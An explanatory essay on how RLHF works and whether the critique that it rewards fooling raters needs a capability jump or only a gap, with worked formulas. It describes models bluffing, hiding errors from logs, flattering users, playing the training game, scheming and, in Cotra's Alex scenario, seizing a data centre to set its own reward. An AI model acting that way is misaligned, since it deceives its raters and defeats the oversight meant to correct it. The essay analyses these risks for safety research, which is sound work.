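# Does the rater-exploitation critique of RLHF need a capability jump or only a capability gap?

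## How does training on human feedback work, and who does the rating?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models have learned to predict text. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and further training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or summarising an article well, but it makes the training depend on the raters' judgement. A rater is anyone whose judgement supplies the reward, and can be a paid annotator, an end user, or either of them working with help from AI. Critics argue that such training rewards a model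 for fooling its raters, and how far that is true depends on what the reward measures.

The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method was attractive because people can often recognise a behaviour that they could neither perform nor specify. RLHF still relies on judging being easier than doing, which is much safer to assume for a two-second backflip than for a long legal memo.

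### From a pretrained model to a trained one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and most later accounts follow its recipe. The researchers started from GPT-3, a pretrained model that had learned to continue text from the internet but had no particular tendency to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for the model to imitate. This first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

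In the second stage, instead of writing answers, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the team got a lot of data from each ranking. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

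In the third stage, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needed no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

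RLHF uses a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more scored attempts than people can supply. In the 2017 experiments, humans gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, so nearly all the reward goes to outputs that no person has looked at. The reward model also usually stays fixed while the other model trains against it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, so any flaw in it remains open to exploitation for the whole run.

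Developers can update the reward model between runs. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely go through the pipeline only once; they keep revising the comparisons, the reward models and the test prompts. Fresh comparisons should use text from the current model or a closely related one, because different models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it learned from. Christiano and colleagues had already found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

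### How comparisons become scores

To turn choices into numbers, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1, so the formula gives about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' points estimating the chance that one beats the other.

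Training infers the scores from the raters' choices. For each recorded comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. If the model scored A at 2 and B at 1 and the rater picked A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the rater picked B, it is about 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the two scores closer together. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict what raters choose.

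None of this includes a term for whether answer A is correct. A high score means that an answer tends to win comparisons, and it can win them by being the less bad of two wrong answers. Lambert makes this point in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The formula also simplifies how people judge. In *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It assumes that one number can capture how good an answer is, but *Lecture 8* describes preferences that drift over time, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

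Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however large the difference in scores. Random errors tend to average out as the number of comparisons grows, but when most raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns their mistake as a preference.

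### The penalty for drifting

If training did nothing but maximise the reward model's score, the results would be poor. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that optimising the reward model without any restraint makes the model's text less coherent. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model. In the form that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives, training maximises the average of

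$$R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reference model would give an answer once in a thousand tries and the trained model gives it once in a hundred, the answer has become ten times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the trained model gives. With $\beta$ at 0.1 (an illustrative value), this answer would contribute a deduction of 0.23 points, which would be outweighed if the reward model scored it a full point higher than the alternatives.

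The penalty becomes infinite if the trained model gives any probability to an output that the reference model would never produce. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits this property with blocking degenerate text that happens to score well. More generally, the penalty keeps the model's writing close to the kind that the reward model scores reliably.

The penalty measures how far the output departs from what the reference model would write, not whether it is false. It therefore protects well against gibberish but rather weakly against plausible errors. The reference model may already write fluent, confident and mistaken paragraphs, in which case making them more common adds little to the penalty.

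### True quality, judgement and predicted judgement

RLHF involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is how good an answer is by the developers' standard, such as whether a summary is accurate, code is secure or advice is sound. The rater's judgement is how good the answer seems to the rater, given what the rater knows, can see and has time to check. The predicted judgement is the reward model's score. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in its formal account, where a human's feedback imperfectly reflects their desires and a reward model approximates that feedback. Training directly optimises only the predicted judgement.

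Raters can therefore misjudge an output's quality, or the reward model can mispredict the raters' judgement. Casper and colleagues describe a case of the first error, in which raters saw only flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching it. The raters' approval was sincere, and a reward model that predicted it perfectly would have rewarded this movement.

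The reward model can also mispredict what raters would approve of. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare words because the repetition triggers a quirk in the reward model. No rater would approve of a page that repeats the word "Javascript", so the rater's judgement was fine and the prediction was wrong. Training too long against a reward model with such flaws, which researchers call over-optimisation, can raise the score while the answers get worse.

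If the reward model mispredicts what its raters prefer, a new round of comparisons will tend to expose the mistake, because the raters will mark the odd outputs down. But if the raters themselves are wrong, a new round from the same raters under the same conditions will confirm the error.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. The models' accuracy is respectable, since a reward model could hardly do much better on choices over which people differ. But these usual measures of success compare predictions with raters' judgements, and raters who agree may share the same mistake.

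A rater's judgement also depends on how they interpret the prompt and what they are told to prioritize. The InstructGPT contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could reasonably have judged the same answer differently in the two phases.

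### Who or what supplies the reward in 2026

AI developers still use paid annotators. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the company engages crowd workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection means comparing answers, as described above. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model confirms that preference data went into the model's reinforcement learning. OpenAI's description of the training data for GPT-5.5 includes material that users, human trainers and researchers provide, but it is too broad to show how much of that material served as a reward.

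This labour is expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference data costs around $500,000 and that the data typically arrives over about six weeks. He expects that some of the data a team buys will never be used in a final model.

End users also supply judgements, mostly without thinking of themselves as raters. Chat applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and sometimes two answers side by side. Anthropic says it may train on chats when a user gives feedback through these buttons or otherwise allows it. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. Users know better than any contractor what they wanted from an answer, but they are often less able to judge whether it was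 right, since many asked because they did not know.

A growing share of comparisons comes from AI graders, which are language models that choose between two answers or score an answer against written criteria. They are fast and cheap, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that a reward model may inherit the grader's biases. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

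Automatic checks don't require a human to give an opinion or find the answer convincing. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, confirm that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, or run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as specified. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from reinforcement learning on rewards of this kind. These checks also have gaps, and Lambert notes that models now sometimes exploit the test software instead of solving the task.

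Human judgement is still needed for work that has no answer key. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, its rewards depend on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and on whether users like them. A program can check whether a sum or a piece of code is correct, but not whether advice to a grieving person was helpful. Anthropic says the later training of Opus 5 aims for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in its "constitution", a document of principles, and a unit test can't check that either. Developers can give such questions to an AI grader, but someone still has to decide whether the grader's verdicts are good. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release and report whether it "feels" right.

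Such tasks are common. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models in 2022, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, against about 18% for the classification and question-answering tasks that automatic metrics handle well. Usage has surely shifted since then, especially towards coding. People are also needed for expert work. Lambert names healthcare and law as fields where developers still need human-written data for the supervised stage, because existing models cannot yet generate good enough examples. In those fields a wrong answer can look professional, and checking it may take a specialist longer than an annotation contract allows.

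## What does the rater-exploitation critique claim?

The rater-exploitation critique generalises from cases in which a wrong answer looks professional and nobody has time to check it. Critics argue that RLHF rewards whatever raters approve, including answers they approve by mistake, so a model that gets better at earning reward will partly be getting better at exploiting raters' mistakes.

The best-known statements of the critique belong to longer arguments about AI systems seizing power, which makes it hard to tell how much ability the critique itself assumes. It helps to split it into five premises:

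1. Raters make systematic errors. This concerns the raters alone.
2. On some tasks, an output that exploits such an error earns more reward than the model's best honest output. This concerns the model's ability relative to the rater's.
3. The model can produce such outputs, and training finds them. This concerns the model's absolute ability.
4. Training strengthens the behaviour. This concerns how reinforcement learning works, and neither ability nor speed.
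5. Nobody corrects the behaviour in time. Speed matters here, and so does relative ability, since people can only correct what they notice.

### Errors that raters share

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the bluntest version of the critique in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He argues in point 20 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict ratings will therefore learn the errors too, because accounting for them makes its predictions more accurate.

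Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper behind modern RLHF, disputes much of Yudkowsky's essay but shares this worry. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he adds that the errors need not be important in themselves, because a model that has learned to copy them may keep doing so in new situations, where the results could be much worse.

The relevant errors are the ones that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that people tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. It also suggests that raters working under the same strain may come to reward different things than they would when rested. If the whole workforce drifts together, checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal the problem. The paper presents this drift only as a possibility and proposes an audit to look for it, so it is weaker evidence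 than the finding about users' views.

Few people seem to dispute that raters err. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team responded to Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), and for two of them the open question was what a model can do with the errors. One mostly agreed with point 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, which would make the process's errors hard for the model to exploit. The other accepted the claim about errors but was unsure whether developers could build in enough self-correction where it matters most.

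### When an error pays

A rater's error affects training in the way the critics describe only if exploiting it gets a higher score than answering honestly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rater would give the model's best honest answer 6 points out of 10. A polished but wrong answer would get 8 points if the rater missed the fault and 2 if the rater caught it. If the rater catches the fault with probability $p$, the wrong answer scores $8 - 6p$ on average, which is higher than the honest answer's score whenever $p$ is below one third.

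$p$ falls if the model gets better at hiding faults and rises if the rater gets more time or expertise. But the model may also get better at the task itself. If its honest answer now scores 7 points, the wrong answer scores higher on average only when $p$ is below one sixth. So a more capable model is not necessarily more exploitative, and a mediocre model can score higher by exploiting a rater who is in a hurry.

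Improving the honest answer doesn't help when the rater dislikes the truth. Ajeya Cotra gives several examples of this in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), including one in which the Catholic Church trains a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by lying about it than by reporting it. Cotra uses the example to show what a model might do when it knows better than its raters. But a model that had never heard of heliocentrism could earn the same approval by repeating what the Church taught, which takes very little skill.

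Other examples in her essay involve things people undervalue. Quick fixes such as diet pills and subprime loans appeal to people despite their long-term harm. People also tend to underinvest in preventing rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many victims, such as air pollution. A model managing a company's supply chain could earn good ratings by making it more efficient from day to day while leaving it more exposed to a rare and very costly shortage. The rater might be capable of understanding the danger but not look for it.

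In point 18, Yudkowsky argues that a high reward doesn't prove that the model did what people wanted, because another way to get one is to "deceive, corrupt, or replace the human operators". This was among the points the DeepMind researchers agreed with most. Deceiving, corrupting and replacing operators require very different levels of ability. The second premise needs only deception, which a chatbot can achieve with one plausible sentence. Replacing the people who control its reward would take a great deal of power over the outside world.

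### What the model must be able to do

Training can only reward outputs that the model produces, so the model needs some absolute ability, but the minimum can be low. The robotic hand that fooled its raters by moving between the camera and the object only had to make that movement at some point for the raters to approve of it, which it could do without any concept of a camera.

Language models already make many errors that RLHF can reinforce, since the text they learned from contains plenty of flattery and confident mistakes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mathematically for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. To a first approximation, RLHF increases sycophancy if, among the answers the model already gives, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than the others.

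A simplified case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a share $s$ of the model's answers endorse a user's mistake before training, that these answers all get the same score, and that this is $\Delta$ points above the score of all the other answers. If training fully optimises the reward minus the usual penalty for drifting, with the penalty's weight at $\beta$, the share afterwards, $s'$, satisfies

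$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If 30% of answers endorse the mistake at first, an advantage of 0.2 points with a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises that share to about 76%. A trick that appears in only one answer in a thousand would stay below 1% with the same advantage. If the advantage were a full point, the trick's share would rise to about 96%.

If the model never produces the trick, $s$ stays at zero. A real training run also samples a limited number of answers, so an exploit that would turn up once in a trillion attempts will probably never be rewarded. The model should therefore learn common, easy exploits first. More elaborate ones have to develop from simpler ones, unless the model can work them out by reasoning about its raters.

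The formula has no term for how quickly the model became capable or for whether it is better than people at anything. It also favours honest answers when these score higher, which is why RLHF is useful.

### Whether anyone corrects it in time

Developers do correct exploitation that they notice, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update of April 2025. Shapira and colleagues propose a more systematic remedy for sycophancy, subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, which keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. But developers can apply this penalty only if they already know that agreement is the problem.

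Correction can therefore fail because events move too fast or because nobody notices anything wrong. Yudkowsky expects sudden gains in ability that would leave little time to react. In 2022 Christiano thought this was probably wrong, but according to 80,000 Hours, a podcast that carried his 2026 lectures, he now considers much faster gains likely in 2027 and 2028. Even if progress is slow, raters could go on for years approving an error they cannot detect.

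How early a developer must catch a failure depends on what is at stake. A developer has to catch a flawed legal summary before a client relies on it, but if the developer misses it, they can still learn from the failure. If the failure were a loss of human control over AI, there might be no later chance to correct it.

### From flattering answers to takeover

The premises support the weak conclusion that RLHF produces some outputs that look better than they are. But people often use them to argue for the strong conclusion that RLHF leads to AI systems taking power from people.

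Cotra is careful about the difference. She writes that if a model only ever told its raters white lies, catered to their politics and put more effort into the parts of its work that they could see, this wouldn't necessarily threaten humanity's existence. Students, consultants and advertisers do such things all the time. Her essay argues for the strong conclusion through a story about a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by "human feedback on diverse tasks", which combines human ratings with automatic scores across many kinds of work. She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

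- AI companies keep building more powerful models, and do not stop before the models could defeat all of humanity.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce models that can do frontier research on their own, and go on improving from there.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra makes the first and third of these assumptions to find out what would happen without special precautions, and does not claim they are true.

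Cotra's argument also requires Alex to understand its own situation, including how its training works and what its raters believe, and to be able to make creative plans towards distant goals. Whatever strategy it learned under close supervision must also lead it to seize control once supervision weakens. In the story, supervision weakens after Magma releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies work so fast that the staff lose track, and Magma can then base rewards only on crude questions such as whether profits are rising. Cotra argues that Alex could then get more reward by taking over the data centre and setting its own reward than by pleasing anyone.

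*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) divides the case for large-scale risk in a similar way. It begins with models that understand their situation and engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend. It then argues separately that models could learn misaligned goals that apply far beyond their training tasks, and that such goals could lead them to seek power. A reader could accept that models deceive their raters but reject either of the later steps.

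Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, doubts that models will acquire such far-reaching goals by default. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, he said that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, so the natural prediction is that models will learn to grab reward in the short term. He said he knows of no "particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, but he finds it plausible enough to work on.

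Shah's objection doesn't undermine the weak conclusion, since an exploitative model does grab short-term reward. It is a serious objection to the strong conclusion, but Cotra's essay suggests one way training could reward longer planning. If developers penalise bad behaviour when they discover it months later, the model that gets the most reward will be one that avoids doing anything they might later discover. How much this matters depends on how often developers revise old rewards and whether models learn to anticipate it. Shah's estimate of a week also describes current practice, which could change.

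### Selection and scheming

A model can exploit its raters without intending to. If some of its answers happen to flatter people and raters choose those answers over others, training makes flattery more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that it is being trained or that raters exist.

Cotra expects Alex to do something more deliberate, which she calls playing the training game. A model plays the training game when it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge, and knowingly disregards their intentions whenever following them would lower its reward. It can do this just to get a high score on the current task. A schemer goes further and behaves well in training so that it can later gain power and pursue its own aims.

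Both the training game and scheming require what Cotra calls situational awareness, which she describes as a matter of degree. Characters in video games give no sign of it, and GPT-3 had little. Dogs have more, since they understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. A university student who knows a professor's political biases and how they affect marks has more still. Cotra expects a model that can do frontier research to understand its situation at least as well as the student does. It would have read about machine learning, and its developers would probably teach it about its position to make it a better assistant.

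The student in this comparison only needs to know which opinions get good marks, even if the professor is cleverer and understands the subject better. Playing the training game therefore requires a fairly high absolute ability to understand people and plan, but the model need not be more capable than the raters overall.

Deliberate exploitation would be harder to remove than a habit of flattery. If training has merely selected the habit, penalising flattery should reduce it. Cotra argues that penalties would instead teach a model like Alex a new way to play the training game. If Magma hired more thoughtful raters, Alex would have an incentive to find out what they overlook. If Magma set traps in which cheating seemed to be rewarded, Alex would have an incentive to learn to recognise them. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex could never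 tell during training that dishonesty would earn more.

This argument shows which strategy would earn the most reward, but training doesn't always find it. Cotra acknowledges this. Some people have suggested to her that honesty might be especially simple or natural for a network to learn, so that training would keep it even if another strategy earned more reward. She finds this unpersuasive and thinks it dangerous to rely on. Observing the model's behaviour may not settle the question, because a model could pass more and more tests either by becoming honest or by becoming good at recognising them.

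### Harmful aims that never earn reward

A commenter on Cotra's post was broadly sympathetic but pointed out that many harmful aims never earn extra reward. Raters may reward a comforting falsehood, but they don't reward a model for hurting people, torturing kittens or taking control from people in ways they can recover from. "Don't harm people" is also a simple rule that human feedback supports very consistently, so the commenter expected it to become a major part of what the model learned, alongside some bad habits from cases where raters were wrong.

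Cotra replied that she basically agreed about training under close supervision, where any bad behaviour that earned reward would be subtle. She argued that plain honesty and friendliness would not earn the most reward, so one could not assume that a more capable model would remain honest and friendly. The reader answered that "honest and friendly" combines separate aims. A model might learn not to tell Stalinists the truth about Stalin and still learn very reliably not to hurt anyone.

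The reader's objection considerably weakens the strong conclusion. Rater error gives a model a reason to deceive people about the specific things they misjudge, but a further argument is needed to show that it would lead to violence or a seizure of power. Cotra accepts that the model would have to infer that seizing control would benefit it, without ever having been rewarded for trying. The objection doesn't affect the weak conclusion, which concerns only the cases where raters reward the wrong thing.

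### Training on a reward and wanting it

Training on a reward does not generally produce a system that wants that reward, although the story of Alex is easiest to follow if Alex does. Christiano and Yudkowsky both grant this, and Yudkowsky's point 16 uses evolution as the example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people generally pursue things like companionship, money and prestige rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible. One of the DeepMind researchers thought Yudkowsky's version went too far, since optimising for a goal usually produces at least more pursuit of that goal inside the system, even if it doesn't produce the exact goal.

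In exploitation by selection, a habit that wins comparisons becomes more common whether the model values reward, values something else or has no values.

The strong conclusion does depend on motives, but both Christiano and Cotra think it can hold despite the objection. Christiano argues that, above some level of capability, models with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so helps them keep their influence over the world. Cotra applies this even to a model that wanted to help people. Where raters made mistakes, honesty would have lowered its reward, so to keep its goal through training it would have had to flatter and mislead them like any other model. Its ratings would then look the same as those of a model with quite different goals, so Magma couldn't use them to tell which it had built.

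This reply works only for a model that already understands its training well enough to plan around it. In a less sophisticated model, a wish to help people could coexist with a habit of telling them what they like to hear, and that habit would cause harm through bad summaries and bad advice.

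## What separates a capability gap from a capability jump?

A model needs more skill to mislead some raters than others. A capability gap is the difference between the model's skill at producing convincing errors and the rater's skill at detecting them, on a given task at a given time. Only those two skills count, and a rater who could not have written a legal memo may still be very good at spotting an invented citation in it.

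A static gap stays the same size, while a widening gap grows, whether slowly or quickly. A gap can widen even if the model never changes. For example, if a company halves the time its annotators have for each comparison, they will miss more.

A capability jump is a rise in the model's ability that is too fast for developers to observe failures and correct the training before the model reaches the next level. Whether a rise counts as a jump therefore depends partly on how quickly the developers can fix faults. Lambert estimates that new preference data typically takes about six weeks to arrive, so a rise over one month could be a jump for a team that needs such data to fix a fault, but not for a team that could fix the same fault in an afternoon.

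An information gap is a difference in what the model and the rater have access to, rather than in their abilities. For example, a coding agent that has run the tests has the results, but a rater who reads only the agent's summary does not know whether the tests passed, even if she is the better programmer.

A capability gap can exist without a jump. An annotator who checks translations from a language she reads badly will keep missing mistakes even if the model never improves. A jump can also happen without opening a gap. Suppose a new model raises skill at concealing mistakes from 2 to 5 on some scale over a weekend, and the rater uses a copy of that model as an assistant, which raises her skill at detecting them from 3 to 6. She is still one point ahead. Keeping that lead requires AI help to improve as fast as the model does, which is far from certain.

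### A bluff with invented numbers

A small example shows what the gap and the jump each contribute. All its numbers are invented for illustration. A model has failed at a task and can either admit this or bluff, by presenting the failure as a success. Let $g$ be the model's concealing skill minus the rater's detecting skill. The chance that the rater catches a bluff is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

The rater's chance of catching a bluff follows the same S-shaped curve that turns scores into preferences in the Bradley-Terry model. She catches half of all bluffs when her skill equals the model's, 73% when she is one point ahead, and 27% when she is one point behind.

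An uncaught bluff earns a reward of 1, a caught bluff earns 0, and admitting failure earns 0.3. The average reward for bluffing is the probability that the bluff goes uncaught, so bluffing earns more on average than admitting failure when the rater catches fewer than 70% of bluffs. That happens when $g$ exceeds $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or about −0.85.

The threshold is negative, so even a model that is weaker than its rater can gain by bluffing. At a $g$ of −0.5, the rater is clearly more skilled than the model and catches 62% of bluffs, but a model that has already failed still earns 0.38 on average by bluffing and only 0.3 by being honest.

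The threshold rises if the developers punish bluffs. If a caught bluff loses 1 point instead of earning nothing, bluffing is worthwhile only when the rater catches fewer than 35% of bluffs. That requires a $g$ above about +0.62, so the model now needs a real advantage over the rater.

| $g$ | Share of bluffs caught | Average reward if a caught bluff earns 0 | Average reward if a caught bluff costs 1 |
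|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| −0.85 | 70% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.62 | 35% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Developers could keep raising the penalty as the gap widens, but it soon becomes extreme. At a $g$ of 3, the penalty for a caught bluff would have to be almost 14 points for honesty to score better than bluffing on average. If the rater also wrongly accused one honest answer in twenty, that penalty would lower the average score of honest answers by about 0.7 points, which could teach the model to avoid hard tasks or to write whatever is least likely to draw an accusation.

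*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models the same relationship in more detail, using Elo scores for an AI overseer and the system it oversees. In its framework, skill at an oversight task rises with general ability only over a middle range. Below that range a system is incompetent at the task, and above it extra ability no longer helps. A jump in general ability could therefore leave the gap on a particular task unchanged.

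The same general lead can also matter much more on one task than on another. If a lead of 400 Elo points carried over fully to a task, it would correspond to a $g$ of about 2.3 and a catch rate of about 9%. The paper estimates that oversight across a general lead of that size would succeed 9.4% of the time in the game Wargames, but 51.7% of the time in Debate. So it makes little sense to ask how far ahead of its raters a model is without naming the task.

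### Two paths to the same gap

Suppose $g$ eventually reaches 3. On a slow path, it rises from the threshold of −0.85 by 0.1 a month and reaches 3 in about 38 months, while the share of bluffs that raters catch falls from 70% to about 5%. Raters still catch at least half of all bluffs for the first eight months, and about one in six after two years. On a fast path, one new model takes $g$ from −0.85 to 3, and the share of bluffs caught falls by the same amount in a single step.

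Once $g$ is 3, bluffing earns 0.95 on average and honesty earns 0.3, whether the gap opened over three years or a weekend. The incentive is the same either way, but the path determines how much warning developers get. A jump removes the 38 months in which they could have noticed a growing problem while their raters could still see much of it, although those months help only if somebody uses them.

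A static gap can also come without much warning. If developers start using RLHF on a task where $g$ is already 3, they never see the catch rate fall. They still catch one bluff in twenty, which gives them many examples to investigate over thousands of ratings. The same is true after a jump. In both cases, the danger is that they assume they have caught nearly all the bluffs.

### The robot hand

The example so far assumes that detecting a fault depends on skill, but a rater can also miss a fault because it is out of view. The standard case is the robot hand that moved in front of an object and only appeared to grasp it. Calling that agent more capable than its raters would be odd, since it had failed at a task that a toddler can do.

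The raters did not need more intelligence or training to catch the trick. A view from the side would have exposed it at once. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

An information gap can make bluffing score better than honesty, however skilled the rater is. In the invented example, suppose the rater can see the relevant evidence only 60% of the time. Even a perfect detector would then catch at most 60% of bluffs, short of the 70% needed for honesty to score better. With a penalty of 1 point for a caught bluff, a perfect detector would make honesty score better as long as the evidence was visible more than 35% of the time.

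### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF rewards under an information gap. In the paper's model, the AI sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only some observations, such as a log file. The rater uses these observations to form a belief about what probably happened, then rates the outcome by its average value under that belief.

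Let $J$ be the true average value of the AI's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it appears to the rater. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything, so it trains the AI to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the behaviour that would truly be best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the AI makes the rater overestimate its results more, and thereby looks better.
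- Overjustification means that the AI makes the rater underestimate its results less, but does so at the expense of the results themselves.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, used his childhood chores to illustrate deceptive inflation and overjustification when he spoke to Filan on the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A boy who wants to go out and play can sweep the dirt under the sofa, which is deceptive inflation. He can also carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working. This is overjustification, because it slows the cleaning and disturbs his parents, who are trying to watch television.

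The main theorem assumes that no behaviour both looks best and is truly best, and that the same state of the world always produces the same observation. Under those conditions, the best-looking behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reasoning is short. Let $\overline{E}^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the results, and $\overline{E}^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then

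$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking behaviour raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side increases. The right side can increase only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the new behaviour is deceptive inflation, because the AI also looks better. If underestimation falls, the new behaviour is overjustification, because the true results are also worse.

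The theorem doesn't depend on how quickly the AI became capable, whether it is cleverer than the rater, or whether it understands the rater. Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately chose a definition of deception that covers behavior learned by trial and error. He also pointed out that better reasoning would not always protect the rater, because even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence can't judge what happens in a room without a camera.

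The theorem concerns the best-looking behaviour possible, given unlimited comparisons. A real training run has limited data and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it may stop well short of that behaviour. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often the best-looking behaviour differs from the truly best one. It shows that the incentive follows from the information gap, but doesn't show that chatbots generally act on it.

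### An installation that fails quietly

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points, and a failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent suppressed the error message, because people dislike hidden failures. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

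In one setting that Lang and colleagues simulated, the installation works half the time. If the agent logs everything, the outcome is worth 11 points when the installation works and −4 when it fails, an average of 3.5. If the agent suppresses errors, a failure is worth −5 instead, and the average drops to 3. But after such a failure, the rater sees only a silent log. She thinks it is equally likely to mean an outcome worth 1 point or one worth −5, so she values it at −2. Suppressing errors therefore appears to her to be worth 4.5 points on average, and RLHF teaches the agent to do it.

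The rater in this setting already suspects a hidden failure half the time. With these rewards, suppressing errors would remain advantageous unless she were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

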